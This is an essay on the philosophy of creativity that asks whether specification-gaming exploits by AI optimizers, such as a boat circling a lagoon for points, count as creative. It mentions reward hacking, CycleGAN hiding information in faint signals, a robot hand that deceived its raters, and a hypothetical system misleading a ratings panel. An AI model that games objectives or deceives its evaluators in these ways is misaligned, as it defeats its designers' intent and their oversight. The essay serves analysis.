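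Some exploits are more useful to others. CycleGAN learns to translate images from one style into another and back. Casey Chu and colleagues had it turn aerial photographs into maps and then rebuild the photographs from the maps. The rebuilt photographs contained details that seemed to be missing from the maps, such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof, because CycleGAN had hidden them in the maps as a signal too faint for people to see. Chu and colleagues used the discovery to show that this kind of training makes a system especially vulnerable to attacks that exploit such hidden signals. An engineer who wanted to hide one picture inside another could also learn from the method.

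A reasonable test of whether the community has accepted an exploit is whether other people go on to use the trick. If they use only the lesson, the community has accepted the report rather than the exploit. Most of the collected exploits, including the boat in its lagoon, seem to be valued for their lessons.

Csikszentmihalyi's lecture includes a looser definition of creativity, as any idea or action that changes how people see, think or act. Exploits meet this definition because they have led researchers to write rewards more carefully, but so would a burglary that persuaded a whole town to change its locks. The full systems model is stricter because the field must select the new thing for preservation, whereas a patch removes the exploit.

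### A field that wants glitches

Speedrunners compete to finish video games as quickly as possible. Many search for programming errors that let a character pass through a wall or skip most of the game, and they name these glitches, teach them to each other and practise them for months. They usually keep separate rankings for different rules. A category called "any%" typically allows any route to the ending, including glitches, while "glitchless" categories forbid them. The community therefore decides which exploits to accept in each category.

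Csikszentmihalyi counts beer-bottle collectors as a field, so he could hardly exclude speedrunners. They would probably admire the hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes, though the researchers regarded the surfing as a flaw in the physics. They would not admire the lagoon boat, because it never finishes, but players who compete for high scores might.

On the systems model, an exploit can be creative in one field and not in another, much as it can be creative by one norm and not by another on Colin's account. Getting a single answer requires choosing a field, and the obvious choice is the one that covers the domain the creator was working in. Van Gogh was painting, so people who know about painting should judge him. But an optimizer steering a simulated boat could be working in boat racing, video games or machine learning, and it belongs to none of those communities.

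### Verdicts that change

The psychologist Robert Weisberg objected in 2015 that judgments of value are too unstable to belong in a definition of creativity. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* retells his main example. Van Gogh died poor and unknown in 1890, and major museums now have his work. Jean-Louis Ernest Meissonier, who painted small, finely detailed scenes of Napoleon and military life, won prizes at the Paris Salon and prestigious commissions, but was fairly obscure by the mid-20th century. If the field's verdict determines whether a painter is creative, van Gogh became creative only after he died, and Meissonier stopped being creative after he died.

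The problem is greatest for psychologists who want to explain creative thinking. *But is it creative?* (2015), a blog post about Weisberg's article, suggests it is absurd for the same mental processes to stop being creative because critics changed their minds. Weisberg proposes dropping value from the definition and defining creativity as intentional novelty.

Csikszentmihalyi accepts that van Gogh's paintings became creative some time after he painted them. This is less strange if "creative" works like "famous", since nobody is puzzled that van Gogh became famous after he died. But people who call him creative usually mean to describe how he painted, not how critics received him. If they adopted Csikszentmihalyi's usage, they could only call his painting "original", a word that also applies to a lot of nonsense.

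The psychologist David Harrington replied to Weisberg in 2018, advising researchers on conceptual and practical grounds to keep value in the definition of creativity. He described the traditional requirement as non-trivial value to some group of people. This wording suggests a partial answer to the problem of changing taste, though Harrington may not have intended it. If value to some group is enough, an artist could become creative after death, as Van Gogh did through his later admirers, but could never stop being creative. Meissonier would remain creative because the Salon valued his paintings, and later indifference can't undo that.

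Under this version, exploits can easily qualify as creative, because speedrunners and people who test benchmarks are groups too, and they value some exploits highly. Whether an exploit is creative would then depend almost entirely on what counts as non-trivial.

### Judging the judges

Anyone who relies on expert judges needs a way to identify them. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* points out that defining an expert as someone who always judges creativity correctly doesn't tell us whom to ask. Amabile avoids this problem by requiring only familiarity with the domain, which a researcher can check without knowing whose judgments are right. Csikszentmihalyi defines a field by its influence on a domain, which a historian can check.

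Another kind of circularity is harder to avoid. If "creative" just means "accepted as creative by the field", a critic who wonders whether a painting is creative is only wondering what she and her colleagues will decide. But critics ask whether the painting is new and whether it is any good, and they argue about the answers.

The members of a field therefore need some standard other than their own agreement. Go players judged Move 37 by whether it helped to win games, Samvelyan's team judged the shield trick by what they had wanted the agents to learn, and speedrunners judge glitches by the time they save. The community gives these standards authority and may revise them, but its agreement can't take their place. This dependence seems to be the main weakness of treating the community as a separate judge of value, though the approach is good at explaining how standards change, as they did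 for van Gogh.

### When the judges know that a machine made it

Judges may also respond to the maker instead of the product. Hennessey and colleagues describe an experiment in which undergraduates rated collages by children and adults. Some judges got the makers' real ages, some got the ages reversed, and some got no age information. Judges who got age information, true or false, gave higher ratings than those who got none, but ratings did not differ significantly between collages labeled as children's and those labeled as adults'.

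Magni, Park and Chao tested whether people judge work by AI fairly. They expected participants to rate the same product as less creative if told that an AI had made it, because participants would assume that the AI had put in less effort. They ran four experiments with 2,039 participants and preregistered two of them. Some comparisons had the same participants rate work labeled as made by AI and work labeled as made by a person, while others used a separate group for each label.

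Other researchers have found this kind of penalty. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes a series of experiments in which participants judged writing more negatively when they knew that a computer had been involved. They were just as harsh when told that a person had used the program as a tool. The experiments used award-winning stories by human writers as well as stories by machines. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports a similar bias against AI-labeled art, which persisted when the AI had only assisted a human artist.

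The ranking can change when judges don't know who made what. In *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students*, participants rated four three-line poems and four oil paintings on a seven-point scale. Half of the works were made by people and half by AI, and participants weren't told which were which. The AI's poems got higher creativity scores than the human ones. Two poems from each source are weak evidence about machine poetry in general, but the result suggests that low ratings for AI work may be partly due to the AI label.

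Some gatekeepers now face this in practice. A 2024 literary competition at the University of California, Santa Barbara, accepted work by people, by AI and by both together. In *Creative Writing and AI*, its head judge, Sowon Park, discusses whether human and AI writing can be told apart and examines the panel's biases and expectations.

These studies are about stories, poems and pictures, and their findings may not apply to exploits. An AI label might even raise the rating of an exploit, because part of the appeal of these anecdotes is that a machine did it. A person who circled the lagoon for points might seem to be playing badly.

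Calling the penalty a bias also conflicts with the strong version of the systems model, because it assumes that the story is equally creative whatever its label. If the field's agreement makes a thing creative, a prejudice that the whole field shares isn't a mistake, and the label really does make the story less creative. Consensual assessment has the same weakness, because judges who share a prejudice will agree with each other and so look reliable. Researchers limit the problem by telling judges very little about who made the products, which suggests that they think there is something for the judges to get right.

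A community's verdict can also become a stated objective. A company could train a system using a panel's creativity ratings as the reward, and the system might learn to win high ratings by misleading the panel, as the robot hand did when it only appeared to hold an object. The judges could call this an exploit only if they had some way to tell that their ratings were wrong.

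## Definitions of creativity without value

Whether value is judged by the stated objective or by the designer's intent matters only if a creative thing has to be valuable. Most theorists assume that it does, but Hills and Bird deny it, and so does Weisberg. On their definitions, the boat's route need not be valuable to be creative, but the program must have used imagination or acted intentionally. The case for calling the route creative is not obviously stronger under those requirements.

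### Three arguments against the value criterion

Hills and Bird treat creativity as an individual's disposition to have new ideas and act on them. They drop the requirement of value for three reasons.

Hills and Bird first argue that creative people sometimes produce things with no value of any kind. A serial killer who keeps finding ingenious ways to murder people is creative, and they think his creativity makes the murders worse, rather than being a small good outweighed by a great harm. Nikola Tesla did productive work on alternating current, but he also proposed a death ray and a camera for photographing thoughts. A false theory can help science when people learn something by refuting it, but Hills and Bird think these two ideas were completely worthless.

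People who think creativity requires value could say that a creative product must be good of its kind, but the failed rack and Frege's inconsistent system are meant to be counterexamples. They could instead say that it must be good for the person who made it. But Johannes Brahms burned many of his compositions, so he can't have been satisfied with them. Making a thing may be fulfilling, but that doesn't make the thing itself valuable. Calling every creative product an achievement doesn't help either, because people can procrastinate creatively.

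Hills and Bird's second argument is that we can recognise creativity before we assess value. The Britannia Bridge of 1850 had to carry trains over the Menai Strait in Wales without obstructing ships. Robert Stephenson ran the trains through two rectangular tubes of wrought iron, which increased the longest wrought-iron span from 10 metres to 140. (Hills and Bird credit his father, George.) Hills and Bird say we can see that this was creative without knowing whether the bridge was beautiful, whether the island of Anglesey gained from the railway, or even whether long spans are better than short ones.

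This example doesn't work well, because we know from the description that the tubes were strong enough for trains. Psychologists who require "effectiveness" mean roughly that, so anyone who calls the bridge creative on this description has already judged that it solved Stephenson's problem. The composer Arseny Avraamov is a better example. He wrote a symphony for factory sirens and made sounds by drawing onto the soundtrack of a film. People can tell that he was creative without knowing whether the music is any good.

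The third argument concerns the astronomer William Herschel, who discovered Uranus and infrared radiation. He also thought that the Moon resembled the English countryside and that the Sun had a cool, inhabited surface. If creativity produces only valuable ideas, some other trait must have produced his mistaken ideas about the Moon and Sun. Hills and Bird find this psychologically unrealistic, since the same powerful imagination explains both these ideas and his discoveries.

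This argument bears most directly on exploits. Layzell's algorithm found both oscillators and radios, using the same board and the same fitness function. It would be very strange to say that it used a different ability to find each, so we should probably call the ability by the same name in both cases.

But the argument doesn't establish what the ability should be called. Someone who thinks that no evolutionary algorithm is creative can accept all of it and not call the oscillators creative either. Someone who thinks creativity requires value could agree that there is a single ability and call it "creativity" only when it produces something good. Hills and Bird reply by appealing to how people ordinarily use the word.

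### Imagination instead of value

Hills and Bird define creativity as a disposition, or a linked set of dispositions, with four parts:

- *Fertility*: the person has many ideas.
- *Originality*: the ideas are new.
- *Imagination*: the ideas come from using the imagination.
- *Motivation*: the person carries the ideas through to completion.

The parts of this disposition have to work together, so someone who has imaginative ideas but never feels like working on them isn't creative. A creative product is the result of exercising the disposition.

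Their companion paper, *Against creativity* (2018), holds that creativity has instrumental value at most, and that being more creative often conflicts with producing things of value. They think creative people tend to produce good work only if they have good models to learn from and the judgment to pick out their better ideas. This describes fairly accurately how an optimizer goes wrong. The search produces a huge number of candidates and selects among them using the written objective, so an exploit gets through when that objective is a poor measure of value.

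The boat's exploit is clearly original, and a program in training tries so many behaviours that it might count as fertile, if behaviours are ideas. The boat also kept at its loop, although "motivation" may be a generous word for that. Imagination is harder to attribute to it. Hills and Bird say they take a liberal view of the forms imagination can take, and they describe it as searching a space of possibilities, which sounds just like what an optimizer does. But they also hold that imagination is essentially representational. To imagine something is to have it in mind, as Stephenson had his tubes in mind before anybody built them.

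Layzell's algorithm doesn't seem to do this. It stores each circuit as a list of switch settings, which someone might call a representation, but nothing uses the list to work out what the circuit would do. AlphaGo is a much better candidate, because it examines possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The boat is probably closer to the circuits, since a system that learns by trial and error needn't represent a route before taking it.

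So Move 37 might be creative on this definition while the lagoon route is not. People who judge by the designer's intent reach the same verdict, but for an unrelated reason. A system like AlphaGo with a badly written objective would find exploits by looking ahead in the same way, and those exploits would count as imaginative if Move 37 does.

It is also hard to credit a single creative result to a trait. Brainard, in *What is Creativity?*, imagines Ted, a teenager who passively watches TikTok videos all day. Once, in a flash of inspiration, he writes, films and edits an original and funny video, then goes back to watching. Ted has done something creative, but he isn't a creative person. Hills and Bird could say that he had the disposition all along and something was suppressing it, but there is no independent reason to believe this. Brainard concludes that creativity belongs primarily to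 processes. This seems right for exploits too, since people want to know about the search that found the lagoon and don't much care whether the program would be inventive at anything else.

### Is an exploit original nonsense?

Hills and Bird point out that the usual argument for the value criterion is invalid. The argument is that there can be original nonsense, that nonsense isn't creative, and that creativity therefore requires value. But these premises show only that creativity requires something besides originality, which could be something other than value.

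Hills and Bird also doubt that the argument is Kant's. Kant says that the products of genius must be exemplary, because there can be original nonsense. But a few pages later he says that taste has to discipline genius, "clipping its wings", and that if one of the two must give way, it should be genius. Genius wouldn't need this discipline if everything it produced were good. They therefore read the first passage as being about beautiful art, which genius produces only when its products are exemplary. The alternative is that Kant wrote "genius" where he meant "spirit", his word for the quality that gives a work life, in a section with "genius" in its title. Their reading seems the more charitable one, though nothing about exploits depends on it.

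Their main reply is a dilemma about whether the nonsense has any content.

1. Suppose it has none, like a random string of letters. Then it plausibly isn't creative, but imagination explains why. Imagination always represents something, so it can't have produced a thing without content.
2. Suppose it has some content. Then it may be creative after all, only to a tiny degree. Linguists already use "creativity" for the ability to produce new sentences, which nearly everyone has. What separates this minimal creativity from the substantial kind is how many ideas a person has and how original and imaginative they are. Value doesn't come into it.

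An exploit differs from both kinds of nonsense because it meets an exact standard. Most of the circles the boat could have steered would have earned few points or none, and anyone who knows the scoring rule can see why its route worked.

That doesn't make the route valuable, because a product can be meaningful and still worthless. Herschel's idea that the Sun was inhabited made sense, but on Hills and Bird's view it had no value. Anyone who wants to exclude worthless products as well as meaningless ones needs a further argument, because an argument against nonsense excludes only the meaningless ones.

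The first half of the dilemma could still apply to the boat. A loop in the water doesn't represent anything, but neither does a bridge, and the content in Stephenson's case was in his idea for the bridge. If the program never had an idea of the loop, there was no content anywhere, and the route is uncreative for the same reason as the random string, even though it isn't nonsense. If the program had some representation of the lagoon and its targets, it would be modestly creative under the second half of the dilemma.

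### Novelty made on purpose

Weisberg calls a product creative if it is novel and somebody made it intentionally, whether or not anyone ever values it. He left value out because judgments of value change, as they did for van Gogh and Meissonier.

Some exploits are creative under this definition. Osei deliberately wrote the policy that hides dirt under a rug, whereas the learning system arrived at the same trick through training. If the trick is unusual enough, the handwritten version is creative and the learned one presumably isn't, even though the behaviour is the same. Likewise, a programmer who deliberately invents a new way to cheat a benchmark is creative, even if the benchmark's owners dislike it.

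Whether the boat meets Weisberg's definition depends on what "intentionally" means. Abraham (2023), in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*, asks how far the intention Weisberg requires has to be conscious. Artists often say their ideas come unbidden. Tchaikovsky wrote in 1878 that the germ of a composition comes suddenly and unexpectedly, and takes root if the composer is ready for it. If a maker had to foresee the product, much of Tchaikovsky's music would fail the test, so the requirement must be looser. Perhaps it is enough that he intended to compose and took up the idea when it came.

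OpenAI's researchers also intended to get something, a program that scored well, and training produced one they hadn't foreseen. Tchaikovsky, however, recognised the germ as something he wanted and developed it, whereas the researchers had no use for the loop. Krenn did take up his program's ten-dimensional state. But if taking up a result is what makes it intentional, then the designers' approval decides the matter again, as it does when people judge value by the designer's intent. The looser reading therefore brings back much of the value criterion.

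The stricter reading keeps value out of the definition but has trouble excluding nonsense. Someone who types 40 letters at random has made something unusual on purpose, so the string appears to count as creative. Hills and Bird can exclude it because the typist imagined nothing. Abraham notes that Frank Barron warned in 1955 against relying on originality alone, because uncommon responses can come from ignorance, randomness or delusion. Requiring intention excludes accidental randomness, but not deliberate randomness or delusion.

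Abraham instead calls an idea creative if it is novel and satisfying. Morris Stein used the word "satisfying" in 1953, and it can apply either to the creator or to the people who receive the idea. A cocktail with anchovies that pleases only the person who mixed it is creative for that person, and it starts to become creative in the larger sense if bars around the world serve it. This definition lets the creator judge the idea but still requires a judgment. The lagoon route didn't satisfy OpenAI, and a high reward satisfies the program only if the program can feel satisfaction.

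The effect of these definitions shows up in Simonton's formula. With U removed, the boat's score no longer depends on whether usefulness means points or racing:

C = N × S = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Kim and Runco's factor for intentionality, written here as I, brings the score down to zero if the program counts as working alone:

C = N × S × I = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0 = 0

Taking value out removes one objection to the boat, but intention can then exclude it just as completely.

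### Creative as a thick concept

The philosopher Julia Sánchez-Dorado argues, against Hills and Bird, that "creative" is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, like "cruel" or "courageous". Calling Maria dogmatic describes her as holding strong beliefs and also criticises her for it. If we approve of how she holds them, we use another word, such as "assertive". In the same way, Sánchez-Dorado says, nobody calls a doodle in the margin of a page creative if they think it is worthless.

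The descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept are supposed to be inseparable. Catherine Elgin illustrates separable parts with the invented word "gred", which applies to whatever is both good and red. A gred mitten is good because it warms the hand, not because it is red. If creativity were simply novelty plus value, it would be like "gred", but Sánchez-Dorado thinks that a creative thing is valuable because of the way it is new. This also rules out things that merely happen to be both new and valuable, such as a reliable old machine painted an unheard-of shade of purple.

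She answers the three arguments by allowing that the value can be very limited. Herschel's ideas about Uranus and about the Moon were both creative and both had some value, though the ones about Uranus were worth more for other reasons, such as predictive accuracy. *Against creativity* uses Leonardo's flying machines as an example of work we can call creative without knowing whether it would function. She finds value in them because they extended earlier studies of flight and helped to show that people are too weak for their weight to fly by flapping. As for creative crimes, she observes that we feel uneasy calling them creative and tend to say that we have to *admit* they were, an unease that would make no sense if the word were neutral.

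Calling a murder creative might still make some sense, though. "Creative" is used so often in praise that it could sound wrong there even if praise is no part of its meaning. Most people who admire Leonardo's drawings probably know nothing about power and weight, so they are unlikely to be responding to the value she identifies. She also doesn't say what the inhabited Moon contributed. Her strongest point may be the doodle, because it is hard to think of a natural case in which someone calls a thing creative and means no credit by it.

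She finds that creative models and methods in science are typically valuable because they make a tradition's assumptions clearer, lead to fruitful work, or help people explore something they don't yet understand. Her example of the first is a hydraulic machine from 1949 that used water running through tanks and pipes to represent money moving through an economy. Few economists built models like it afterwards, but it made the assumptions behind economists' theories visible and let them explore policy questions by working the valves.

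The lagoon boat does surprisingly well by that standard. It very clearly exposed the assumption that a game's score stands for playing well, and it did so through its novelty, since a boat that merely raced badly would not have exposed it. A tenth exploit that taught the same lesson would have a much weaker claim. The radio does better than the boat because it served an exploratory purpose. Sánchez-Dorado was writing about models that scientists build deliberately, so she might not accept this extension. If she did, a definition that requires value would admit the boat more readily than two definitions that don't.

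### Creativity as successful exploration

Brainard also keeps value in the definition, but only epistemic value, the kind that belongs to knowledge and understanding. On this view, creativity is successful exploration, which always has this value. Even Tesla's thought camera had some, because Tesla understood that if thoughts formed images on the retina, someone could in principle photograph them. That conditional may be true even though thoughts don't form such images. The serial killer gains an understanding of how to stalk people, and a detective who anticipates his moves gains the same understanding but uses it differently.

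Exploration, in her sense, is deliberate, and the explorer has no fixed plan for reaching the destination. So following a recipe exactly isn't creative, and taking a guided tour of a city isn't exploring it. The result must also be new to the explorer. In her example, a comedian who writes down a good joke and then realises that she heard it in somebody else's set has tried to explore but failed.

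So an exploit that fails to do what the designer wanted could still be a success in this sense. Success would require that someone set out to discover something, had no prescribed route, and came to know or understand something new to them. Exploits usually turn up in parts of the search space that nobody has explored.

Brainard holds that only agents can be creative and that current AI models aren't capable of full-fledged creativity because they lack agency. She doesn't think they fall short because they are formulaic. The chess computer Deep Blue worked through possible moves mechanically, but it isn't clear to her that AlphaGo followed a prescribed course in that way. If we set agency aside, the boat's program might meet the epistemic condition, because Brainard follows Elgin in counting techniques among the things people can understand, and the program acquired a technique. But acquiring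 a technique may not amount to understanding it.

The researchers are agents, and some of them were exploring. Batra's team removed the rule against falling over to see what would happen. That fits her account well, with the team as the explorers and the algorithm as their instrument. OpenAI's researchers also learned something from the lagoon, but running a benchmark is closer to following a recipe, and they weren't looking for a flaw in the score.

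This account may make epistemic value too easy to achieve. Anyone who deliberately makes something new to them learns at least what they have made. A person typing random letters, for example, learns which letters came out. If that is enough, the value condition excludes almost nothing that the novelty and deliberateness conditions don't already exclude, and Hills and Bird could accept it with little change to their view. Otherwise, the account needs a threshold for how much learning counts.

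### Dropping agency as well

Adrian Currie and Derek Turner would remove the condition that stops the boat in most of these accounts. Currie and Turner (2023), in *Creativity Without Agency*, argue that biological evolution is creative, with the horned and frilled skulls of the ceratopsid dinosaurs as their main example. A process can have what they call flair, without any goals or understanding, if it meets four conditions:

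1. It combines old elements, explores a range of possibilities or changes what is possible, which are Boden's three kinds of creativity.
2. It is sensitive to its context.
3. It is spontaneous, in the sense that its results are hard to predict.
4. It prompts people to ask how it happened.

The boat's training appears to meet all four. It explored the ways of steering a boat, the loop fitted the timing of the targets, nobody at OpenAI predicted it, and people have been explaining it ever since. Currie and Turner mention sophisticated AI systems as obvious candidates but don't assess any. They accept that nobody should praise evolution, since it has no intentions, but they think praise is separate from creativity.

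On their second account, a process is creative if its products reward aesthetic attention and if learning about the process deepens that attention. The footage of the boat may well qualify, since it is funny to watch and funnier once the viewer knows the scoring rule.

Other philosophers are moving in this direction because of AI. In *Creativity in the Age of AI*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) argue that intentional agency should be dropped as a general condition of creativity, although it still matters in particular contexts. Pearson's earlier account of harmful creativity required a justified belief in purposeful agency, a requirement the evolved radio did not easily meet.

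In the table below, "stated" marks a verdict that follows from what a theorist has written about the definition or about machines in general. "Inferred" marks a verdict that comes only from applying the definition to the boat, which the theorist might well dispute.

| Definition | Is the lagoon route creative? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard definition: original and effective | No verdict until someone chooses a judge | Stated |
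| Standard definition with Kim and Runco's intentionality factor | No, if the machine produced it alone | Stated |
| Hills and Bird: fertility, originality, imagination, motivation | Probably not; slightly, if the program represented the route | Inferred |
| Weisberg: novel and intentional | No, unless "intentional" is very loose | Inferred |
| Abraham: novel and satisfying | Not for OpenAI; perhaps for an amused onlooker | Inferred |
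| Sánchez-Dorado: novelty and worth entangled | Yes, in a limited way, for what it exposed | Inferred |
| Brainard: successful exploration | No, because current AI models lack agency | Stated |
| Currie and Turner: flair without agency | Yes | Inferred |
| Currie and Turner: products that reward aesthetic attention | Probably yes | Inferred |

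## Whether "uncreative by definition" is a finding or a choice of words

The lagoon route could be uncreative under one definition of creativity and creative under another. Calling it either one "by definition" may therefore reflect only how the speaker uses the word, rather than a conclusion about the boat.

Of the theorists discussed so far, Hills and Bird come closest to saying "uncreative by definition", in a reply they imagine from a defender of the standard account. This defender would call Herschel's ability creativity only when it produced something valuable, so using it to produce worthless ideas is "by definition not to be called 'creative'".

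### What a definition can get wrong

A *stipulative* definition gives a word a meaning without claiming that anyone has used the word that way before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. After that, "raimexes are rational" is certain, and nobody needs to examine a raimex to check it. A stipulation can't be false, but it can be faulty. One of the entry's examples defines "x is G" as:

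x > y and x < 10

The number 5 is a G if y is 3 but not if y is 7. Because the definition doesn't specify y, nobody can tell which numbers are Gs.

A *descriptive* definition also aims to fit the way people already use a word, so a poor fit is an objection to it. The entry distinguishes three grades of fit:

- The definition has no actual counterexamples. "The first President of the United States" picks out George Washington in this sense, although someone else could have been first.
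- It has no possible counterexamples. Most philosophers would say this of "water is H₂O".
- It gives the word the right sense. "Water is H₂O" fails here, because the two expressions don't mean the same thing to the people who use them.

An *explicative* definition falls between the two. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that works better for a particular purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar to the old one in the uses that matter, fruitful for theory and as simple as the other aims allow. Similarity can give way to fruitfulness, as when biologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which once included whales, with a more useful one that left them out. On Carnap's view, an explication is better or worse for a purpose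 rather than correct, and people with different purposes can keep different explications of the same word.

A person who says "uncreative by definition" could be using any of these kinds of definition. If the definition is a stipulation, the statement can't be refuted by evidence, but it shows only how the speaker uses "creative." If it is descriptive, the speaker is making a claim about how people use the word, which evidence could refute. If it is an explication, the speaker is recommending a usage and should give reasons for it.

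Colin writes that a definition is "a matter of convention, not of fact", which is truest of stipulated definitions. But he also makes a factual claim about usage when he predicts that researchers' writing on creativity will fall into clusters that use the word in different senses, and he suggests a way to test this.

### The argument written out

The case against the boat is short:

1. Creative things are valuable.
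2. The boat's route isn't valuable.
3. So the boat's route isn't creative.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and anyone who adopts the standard definition accepts by definition that creative things are valuable. But no definition of creativity tells us that the boat's route has no value. That is a verdict on one route through one lagoon, and the standard definition doesn't settle who gives it. Written in full, the definition has the same fault as the definition of G:

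x is creative = x is new, and x is valuable by standard y

The argument looks stronger than it is because people can change the standard of value between premises without noticing. "Creative things are valuable" is most plausible if any standard counts, while "The boat's route isn't valuable" is most plausible if the standard is what OpenAI wanted. Read that way, the premises don't support the conclusion, because a route that was worthless to OpenAI may have value by another standard.

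We can repair the argument by giving y the same meaning throughout, but then one of the premises becomes doubtful. If y can be any standard, the second premise has to be that the route is valuable by no standard, which is false because the route scores well on the stated objective. If y is always what the person who set the task wants, the first premise has to be that creative things always give that person what they want. This might be true, but it needs an argument.

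Carnap dealt with a similar slip in the philosophy of science. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about evidence, taken together, imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap pointed out that "confirms" can mean either making a hypothesis likely or making it more likely than before. A clue that raises the probability that the butler did it from 1 percent to 20 percent confirms his guilt only in the second sense, because he is still probably innocent. Some of Hempel's assumptions concerned one meaning and some concerned the other, and the absurd result disappeared once Carnap separated them.

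### Writing the judge into the definition

If the definition requires a creative thing to be valuable by the designer's intent, then no exploit is creative, because exploits fail that intent by definition. This conclusion is as certain as "raimexes are rational", and no footage of the boat could support or undermine it.

People might still have to investigate whether a solution is an exploit, as Krenn did with his program's tenth dimension. His finding was about optics and would have been the same under any definition of creativity.

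If value instead means a high score on the stated objective, every new exploit is creative by definition, which is no more a discovery about exploits than the opposite verdict was. Calling an exploit creative still requires evidence that it is new, though, because a creative thing must meet every requirement, while failing the value requirement is enough to make it uncreative without further evidence.

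The table gives the result for several ways of filling in y.

| Standard written into the definition | Verdict on an exploit | What someone still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's intent | Uncreative by definition | Whether the solution is an exploit |
| The stated objective | Valuable by definition, and creative if new | Whether it is new |
| The field's acceptance | None by definition | How the field received it |
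| Any standard that somebody holds | Creative if new and somebody values it | Whether anybody does |
| Left open, as "creative by standard y" | Creative by some standards and uncreative by others | Which standard the speaker means |

### How people use the word

Hills and Bird test the imaginary defender's claim against ordinary speech. If worthless ideas were uncreative by definition, calling one creative should sound like a clear oxymoron, as "married bachelor" does. They think it doesn't, and that people commonly use the word for ideas that are useless or very bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on creativity agrees that "evil creativity" isn't a contradiction in terms, and says it is ad hoc to deny that creative things can be bad.

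The entry also gives defenders of value a helpful comparison with the word "progress". All progress involves change, but people call a change progress only if they think it is good. "Creative" may work similarly, but its connection to overall goodness seems weaker, since "a creative murder" needs no explanation while "disastrous progress" sounds like a joke or a protest. "Creative" may still require some narrower sort of value.

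The same test counts against both ways of settling the case by definition, since neither seems to match what people mean by "creative." Researchers who collect exploits use phrases like "a creative exploit" with no apparent strain, though the phrase would be a contradiction if creativity required satisfying the designer. It also sounds fine to call an exploit new, high-scoring and uncreative, for instance when a program found the expected answer in an unprotected file. That would be a contradiction if creativity were simply novelty plus a high score.

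Testing whether a phrase sounds odd can show what a word means, but it may not show everything that is necessarily true of the things the word names. "This water contains no hydrogen" couldn't be true, yet it doesn't sound like a contradiction to somebody who knows no chemistry. A defender could therefore accept Hills and Bird's point about language and still maintain that creative things always turn out to have value. But that is a claim about creative things, so the defender would have to support it with cases and could no longer say it was true "by definition".

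Surveys would be better evidence than philosophers' sense of what sounds right. Psychologists have studied loopholes, in which a person follows the words of a request but defeats its purpose, much as an exploit does with an objective. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* reports a survey of 260 parents about 425 children, which found that the behaviour was frequent and varied. *Learning Loopholes*, a set of four studies with 733 participants, found that children began using loopholes at around five or six years old.

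BOLD, a website about children's learning, describes a study in which 108 children aged four to nine considered 12 such scenarios. In one, a father tells Bo it's time to get in the tub. Bo can take a bath, keep playing with his toys, or climb into the empty tub and play there. The children thought that loopholes would get a child into more trouble than obeying but less than disobeying, and found them funnier than either. Tomer Ullman, one of the researchers, compares loopholes to puns because both combine two incompatible things.

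These ratings measured trouble and humour, so we can't infer from them whether the children would have called Bo creative. Adults writing about the research do use such language. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health-news site, reports the researchers' hope that teachers and caregivers will see loopholes as "creative and funny", and Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’* calls the behaviour clever. This is weak evidence that people who know an instruction's purpose will still praise a child for evading it. The praise may depend on what is at stake. *Skirting the Sacred*, by Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, proposes that people treat loopholes more leniently than defiance only when no moral violation is involved.

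Admiration for Bo may not carry over to the boat either. According to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), a person exploiting a loophole must represent their own goals, infer the other person's, recognise that the two conflict, and notice an ambiguity in the instruction. For example, someone whose friend asks for "some" of a thing might hand over one, knowing that the friend wanted several. People who enjoy Bo's joke are probably responding partly to his understanding of his father. The boat's program had no understanding of anyone, or even that anyone wanted a race. Some language models may be closer to Bo, and the paper tests how well they can reason about loopholes.

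### Banning the word

Even perfect evidence about usage might not settle what people are arguing about. *Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, starts with William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Some onlookers say that the man goes round the squirrel, and others deny it. He does go round it if that means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means getting behind it at some point. Once the onlookers separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

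Chalmers calls a dispute *verbal* if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. To detect one, he bans the word and asks whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. The new disagreement must be part of the old one, so that reasonable parties who settled it either way would also agree on the original question. People who dispute whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can still argue, without using "murderer", about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. But if the dispute is over whether Pluto is a planet, they may have little left to say without the word "planet".

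Suppose Ana calls the lagoon route creative and Ben denies it. Chalmers would replace the banned word with two new ones:

- *Creative₁* means new and high-scoring on the stated objective.
- *Creative₂* means new and wanted by the people who set the objective.

Ana and Ben agree that the boat beat human scores and never finished the race, so they agree that its route was creative₁ but not creative₂. If they disagree about nothing else, their dispute was only about how to use the word "creative", like the dispute over the squirrel.

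But Ana and Ben may also disagree about facts. Ana might think the program had some representation of the loop before steering it, while Ben thinks it stumbled into the loop. If settling that question either way would make them agree about the route, their disagreement is about how the program works, and somebody could examine the program. They might instead disagree about whether a search that finds this kind of loophole will also find good designs, which an experiment could test.

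Ana and Ben may still differ over whether researchers should follow psychologists' usage of "creative". Resolving this would end their dispute, but only by settling what they should mean by the word, and Chalmers excludes leftover disagreements of this kind.

Ben could object that he and Ana still disagree about whether creative₁ or creative₂ is *really* creativity. Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what depends on this. A linguist could find out which one fits ordinary usage better, but that wouldn't change the facts about the boat.

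A more serious objection is that some words may be impossible to replace. Banning the only moral word in a language would leave its speakers with real moral disagreements they couldn't state. If "creative" is a thick concept, whose description and praise can't be separated, creative₁ and creative₂ may both leave something out. Chalmers expects irreplaceable words to be rare and to involve especially basic concepts. "Creative" doesn't look like one of them, because people can discuss the boat's novelty, skill, usefulness and charm without it. Still, Ana and Ben should also ask whether they admire the route, since creative₁ and creative₂ may not express that.

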